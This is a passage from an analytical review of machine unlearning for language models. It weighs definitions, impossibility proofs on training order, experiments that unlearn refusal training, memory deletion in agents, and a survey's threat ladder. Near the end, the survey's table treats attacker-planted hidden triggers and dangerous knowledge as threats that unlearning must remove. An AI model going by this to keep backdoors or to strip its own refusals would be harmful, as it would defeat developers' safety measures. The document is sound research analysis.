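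Retraining doesn't achieve this. On ImageNet, accuracy on the forget set was 84.06% for the original model and 33.07% for the retrained one. But the retrained model's sets still included the right label nearly as often, with a miss rate of 0.08 compared with 0.06 for the original. (The table labels these figures as percentages, but the sets were meant to miss 5% of the time, so they are probably proportions, 8% and 6%.) Alkhatib and colleagues treat this as evidence that the retrained model hasn't forgotten enough. It could also mean that the model became less certain and its sets grew, since larger sets are more likely to include the right label. The table doesn't report how large the sets were.

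The general definition must also be applied carefully to toxicity, one of the harms that motivates it. Alkhatib and colleagues suggest grading outputs by how toxic they are, but the retain and forget conditions use the same grade. If polite text gets a high grade, the forget condition requires outputs on forgotten inputs to be mostly rude. If toxic text gets a high grade, the retain condition requires toxic outputs on ordinary inputs. The definition works if the grade instead measures agreement with the stored answer, because the model should agree with the normal answers and disagree with the toxic ones. It is then an output-failure score with a statistical guarantee.

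The paper answers three objections:

| Objection | Reply |
|---|---|
| Data protection law concerns how a company processes data, so a promise about outputs may not be enough. | Unlearning has purposes beyond the GDPR, and separate work on protecting the weights can deal with where data came from. |
| Someone must decide in advance which harm to grade. | Matching a retrained model only hides that decision, while a stated grade makes it visible. |
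| The guarantee may fail if real inputs differ from the test inputs, especially when people probe the model deliberately. | Statisticians have methods that allow for such shifts. |

The reply about grading is persuasive. The reply about the law is a large concession, because the novelist's lawyer could still have a valid complaint about a model that meets the definition. The reply about changed inputs is the weakest. Someone attacking a chatbot deliberately chooses prompts unlike any the developer tested, and a method that allows for a known amount of change can't limit how different those prompts will be.

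Alkhatib and colleagues insist that output control is broader than output suppression because it covers any mechanism, including changes to the weights. A filter alone would still satisfy it. They warn that giving the same fixed reply to every forgotten input would show an observer which inputs the developer wanted forgotten, but neither of the two conditions rules this out.

### The order of training

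Retraining equivalence may also be out of reach for the usual quick methods. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2025) studies "local" methods, which use only the gradients on the forget set, such as gradient ascent and NPO without a retain set. Developers train language models in stages, such as general instruction following, then mathematics, then safety, and two models can go through the same stages in a different order. Local methods have no access to that order.

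The order of training matters even in an invented model with a single weight. The best value of the weight is 1 for dataset A and 0 for dataset B. The weight starts at 0, and each stage of training moves it halfway to the best value for that stage's data. Training on A and then B moves the weight to 0.5 and then back to 0.25. Training on B and then A leaves it at 0 and then moves it to 0.5. If A is the forget set, the retrained reference is trained only on B, so its weight is 0 whichever order the company used.

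Gradient ascent on A pushes the weight away from 1. Suppose each step increases its distance from 1 by 10%.

| Steps of gradient ascent | Trained on A, then B | Trained on B, then A | Retrained reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 7 | −0.46 | 0.03 | 0 |
| 20 | −4.05 | −2.36 | 0 |

Three steps are right for one model and seven for the other, and the gap between them grows by 10% each time.

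Yu and colleagues proved a general version of this for linear regression with more weights than the data can pin down. They assume two training stages, each of which fits its own data while staying close to the previous weights, followed by gradient ascent on the forget set. If $d$ is the average squared difference between the two models' predictions on new inputs, then after enough steps $t$

$$d\ge c\,(1+\rho)^{2t}$$

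where $c$ and $\rho$ are positive numbers that depend on the data and the step size. In the example above, $\rho$ is 0.1. Two models that are far enough apart can't both be close to the same reference, so at least one of them has failed.

The theorem doesn't cover methods that use the retain set, methods like SISA that prepare for deletion during training, or certified methods with more access to the data or the model. It also doesn't rule out stopping at a different point for each model. In the example, a developer who knew the right stopping points could get both models very close to the reference, but the forget set alone isn't enough to find them. In models with many weights, such points may not exist.

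#### Experiments on language models

The proof concerns linear models, so Yu and colleagues also ran experiments on five Llama and Qwen models with roughly 1 to 14 billion weights. They fine-tuned each one in four stages: instruction following, TOFU's invented authors, school mathematics, and refusing unsafe requests. The refusal stage came first, second, third or last, and the other three always kept the same order. The aim was to remove the effect of the refusal stage. (They chose it to study training order, not because anyone would want a less cautious model.)

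The table shows how far the average log probability of refusals fell after one pass of unlearning. Higher numbers mean more suppression.

| Position of the refusal stage | Llama 3.1 8B: gradient ascent | Llama 3.1 8B: NPO | Qwen 2.5 14B: gradient ascent | Qwen 2.5 14B: NPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 14.85 | 2.18 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Second | 7.20 | 2.21 | 1.37 | 1.02 |
| Third | 8.22 | 3.45 | 2.70 | 2.31 |
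| Last | 2.92 | 0.68 | −0.86 | −0.86 |

Unlearning was usually slowest when the refusal stage had come last, which Yu and colleagues call the recency effect. On Qwen 14B, refusals even became slightly more likely, although the training was meant to suppress them. The paper reports one exception to the recency effect among its 15 combinations of model and method, but its table shows two, both with SimNPO on Qwen models.

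Side effects also varied with the order. After gradient ascent on Llama 2 13B, the change in school mathematics accuracy differed by about 24 percentage points between the best and worst orders.

A smaller experiment trained Llama 3.2 3B on two differently worded unsafe answers and one refusal for each of 40 prompts, using six training orders. It then applied gradient ascent to one of the unsafe wordings. The other unsafe wording also became less likely in two of the orders, but only the targeted wording did in the other four. Whether unlearning produces a squeezing effect may therefore depend on a model's training history as well as on the unlearning method.

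Yu and colleagues set out to show that the altered models differ from one another, and found that they do, often within a few steps. This makes it very unlikely that a local method can guarantee a match with a retrained model for every model it receives. But none of these experiments measured how far any particular model was from a retrained one.

#### The missing information

Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026), in *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization*, found a related limit that doesn't depend on training in stages. For example, suppose a program learns a cut-off by storing the smallest number labelled "positive". It stores 3 whether the positives are 3, 5 and 10 or 3, 9 and 10. Retraining without the 3 would give 5 in the first case and 9 in the second. A method that has only the stored 3 and the request to forget it can't determine which is right.

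The program could avoid the problem by storing more. For a version of this task with $n$ examples drawn from $N$ possible values, ordinary learning requires storing about $\log(N/n)$ bits of information about the data. Supporting the deletion of up to $m$ examples requires storage that grows at least in proportion to $m\log(N/n)$. With a million possible values and 1,000 examples, ordinary learning takes about 10 bits, while preparing for 100 deletions takes on the order of 1,000 bits. A model designed to delete people's data on request may therefore have to store more information about everyone in the meantime, which is a drawback if the purpose is privacy.

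These proofs are for simple learners, and large language models memorize a great deal anyway. But both results suggest that a developer who wants retraining equivalence will probably need something besides the finished model and the forget set, such as retained data or records of training.

Yu and colleagues show that an unlearning method can't be local, ignore the training history and guarantee retraining equivalence all at once, so developers have to give up at least one of the three. The researchers consider giving up retraining equivalence as one option, but their theorem doesn't favour that option over the others. It rules out the guarantee for a popular class of methods, and someone who needs the guarantee could equally well conclude that she needs different methods.

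### Objections to the retrained reference

#### Cost

Yoon and colleagues reply to the usual complaint, that retraining a large model is too expensive, by arguing that a goal doesn't change just because it is hard to reach. They say a developer who can't retrain should either name a substitute for the reference or claim a different goal, such as non-disclosure.

They suggest several substitutes. If the forget set entered during fine-tuning, the developer can repeat only that stage without the forget set. She can also retrain a smaller model, or use a copy saved before the model was trained on the forget set. All have flaws. A saved copy also lacks everything the model later learned from other data. A small model retrained without the diary might name the novelist's birthplace 20% of the time, while a large one would do so 40% of the time.

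Alkhatib and colleagues extend the objection by pointing out that researchers routinely train the reference model anyway to check that their unlearning method works, so they still do the training that unlearning was meant to avoid. This would be a serious problem for a company that had to do it for every request. It matters less in research, where a few such comparisons could establish whether a method is reliable enough to use without them.

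#### Duplicated facts

When a retrained model still gives the answers because other documents repeat the facts, Yoon and colleagues reply that it is using authorized data.

The reply works for newspapers that reported the novelist's birthplace independently. It works less well for a copy of the leaked diary on another website. That copy is in the retain set only because nobody listed it, which doesn't make it authorized. The definition is still coherent, but a company could satisfy it by drawing up an incomplete list.

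#### Hallucination

Yoon and colleagues reply that if the retrained reference model outputs made-up answers, the altered model should too, and that making it respond with "I don't know" instead is a separate policy choice.

A company could do both. It could first remove the diary's influence and compare the result with the reference, then train the model to decline questions it can no longer answer. The refusal training would intentionally make the final model differ from the reference, so the company would have to report the comparison it made before that training.

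#### Weights and behavior

Alkhatib and colleagues argue that having weights close to a retrained model's guarantees nothing about a model's behavior. For example, a model that computes $a\times b\times x$, with $a=1{,}000$ and $b=0.001$, outputs $x$, but raising $b$ by only 0.001 doubles the output. The researchers also flipped the signs of some first-layer weights in five image classifiers. This changed the weights by at most 2% overall, but accuracy fell by between 12% and 82%.

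This is a good reason not to measure unlearning by the distance between two sets of weights, but it doesn't refute the certified-removal definition of indistinguishability that the paper quotes. That definition already covers behavior, since it requires removal and retraining to be nearly equally likely to produce a model that insults the novelist when provoked. As further evidence, the paper reports that a certified method's model and a retrained model focused on different parts of one image. This proves little, since two retrained models can also differ from each other.

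Their remaining complaints are stronger. A company can forge a training log, as Thudi and colleagues showed, and a retrained model may still do what the user objects to. CommonCanvas, for example, draws recognizable versions of both SpongeBob SquarePants and Mickey Mouse. Yoon and colleagues could accept all of this and still call the rights holder's complaint a matter of output policy. The disagreement between the two papers is more about which problem to call "unlearning" than about how models behave.

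### Keeping the word and adding qualifiers

A simpler option is to keep "unlearning" as a general term and specify the kind, such as "data unlearning" or "behavior unlearning". Yoon and colleagues consider this a reasonable compromise, as long as each qualifier also determines what counts as evidence. They worry that a paper could claim data unlearning in its introduction and then report success because ROUGE fell to zero.

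Triantafillou and colleagues are less satisfied with qualifiers, because a term like "data unlearning" could describe either the data a developer gives the method or what the method removes from the model, and these can differ. Training against the same 100 toxic passages might change almost nothing, remove only those passages, or remove toxicity in general. The researchers also doubt that it's enough for each paper to define its own terms, because shared terms make it easier to compare results and choose suitable methods.

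Both criticisms are fair, but the alternatives have a worse problem. Under one proposal, the 28% model has undergone unlearning and the 8% model hasn't, while the other proposal reverses this. If both vocabularies spread, readers will have to know which one an author follows to understand the word. Triantafillou and colleagues cite Yoon and colleagues as having a similar motivation but a different perspective, and keep their own terms. Radić and colleagues use "unlearning" to mean closeness to retraining. "Untraining" is clear and has few earlier uses to cause confusion, so it could be useful however "unlearning" ends up being used. A qualifier that names the reference, such as "unlearning relative to a model trained without the diary", would serve the same purpose without a new term.

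#### A vocabulary for systems with memory

In their survey, Xu and colleagues take roughly the qualified approach. Their terms also cover agents, which are AI systems that plan, use tools and keep memories between tasks.

| Term | What it means |
|---|---|
| Data deletion | Removing a source record |
| State deletion | Removing an item from a memory, search index, cache or prompt |
| Behavioral suppression | Blocking an output while the influence behind it may be recoverable |
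| Knowledge editing | Replacing one association with another |
| Parametric unlearning | Changing weights in order to remove something |
| System-level unlearning | Coordinating changes across all the affected parts, then checking that the removal lasts |

"Parametric unlearning" describes an attempt to unlearn, and Xu and colleagues stress that changing a model's weights doesn't prove the attempt succeeded. They use a separate term, "functional forgetting", for forgetting that helps a model learn or adapt, because better performance isn't evidence that anyone's data has been removed.

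The terms for agents are useful because none of the three proposals was written with stored memories in mind. In one example, a user's old address passes from a record into a summary of her profile and then into a saved reply. Deleting the record leaves the address in the summary and the reply. Xu and colleagues call this split forgetting, where information is removed from one place but is still available through another.

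In one audit, researchers planted made-up secrets in 50 conversation histories, deleted the original entries, and tried to extract the secrets word for word. With Gemma 3 12B, the leakage score for the worst-affected memory store was 0.20 when summaries of the conversations remained. Rewriting the summaries reduced the score to 0.11, and deleting everything reduced it to zero. A partial repetition with GPT-4o-mini gave similar results. The researchers didn't check whether the secrets could return after later conversations.

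Another study in the survey changed both the memory and the weights of a medical question-answering system. After deletion, searches of the memory never returned the targeted items, so the state deletion worked by its own standard, but the system still answered 73% of the questions about those items correctly. Whether that is a failure depends on how well a system that never had the items would do, so the retrained reference is still useful alongside the new terms.

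Removing an agent's ability to use a tool is also different from removing its permission. In the ToolDelete study, researchers trained a model to lose its ability to use 20% of its tools. Its score on tasks that needed those tools fell from 75.7 to 28.7, while its score with the other tools stayed at about 73. A company could instead withdraw permission to use the tools and leave the skill in the model's weights. Neither change would delete the files or messages the agent had already created with those tools.

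#### Three levels of forgetting

*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* proposes a ladder with three levels. At the lowest, behavioral suppression, the model stops giving the answers under ordinary prompts. At the middle level, representation-level attenuation, the information is also weaker inside the model, but some of it may be recoverable. At the top, true forgetting, the model is equivalent to one retrained without the forget set. The survey then matches each kind of threat to the lowest level that would be an adequate defense:

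| Threat | Level needed |
|---|---|
| Reciting copyrighted text | Behavioral suppression |
| Leaking memorized personal data | Representation-level attenuation |
| Confident false statements | Representation-level attenuation |
| Dangerous knowledge | True forgetting |
| Hidden triggers planted by an attacker | True forgetting |

The survey concludes that none of the methods it reviewed reliably reaches the top level. It is sensible to ask which attacker a defense has to stop.

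But retraining equivalence shouldn't be the highest level in a ranking of safety. A model retrained without a sample of virology papers would still know the virology in the others, so it would meet the survey's definition of true forgetting and still be dangerous. The same problem arises with hidden triggers if the operator has found only some of the doctored data. Both threats should be judged against the clean reference, but the survey defines true forgetting by the partial one. In the example of the toxic passages, the model at the highest level still insults people 28% of the time.
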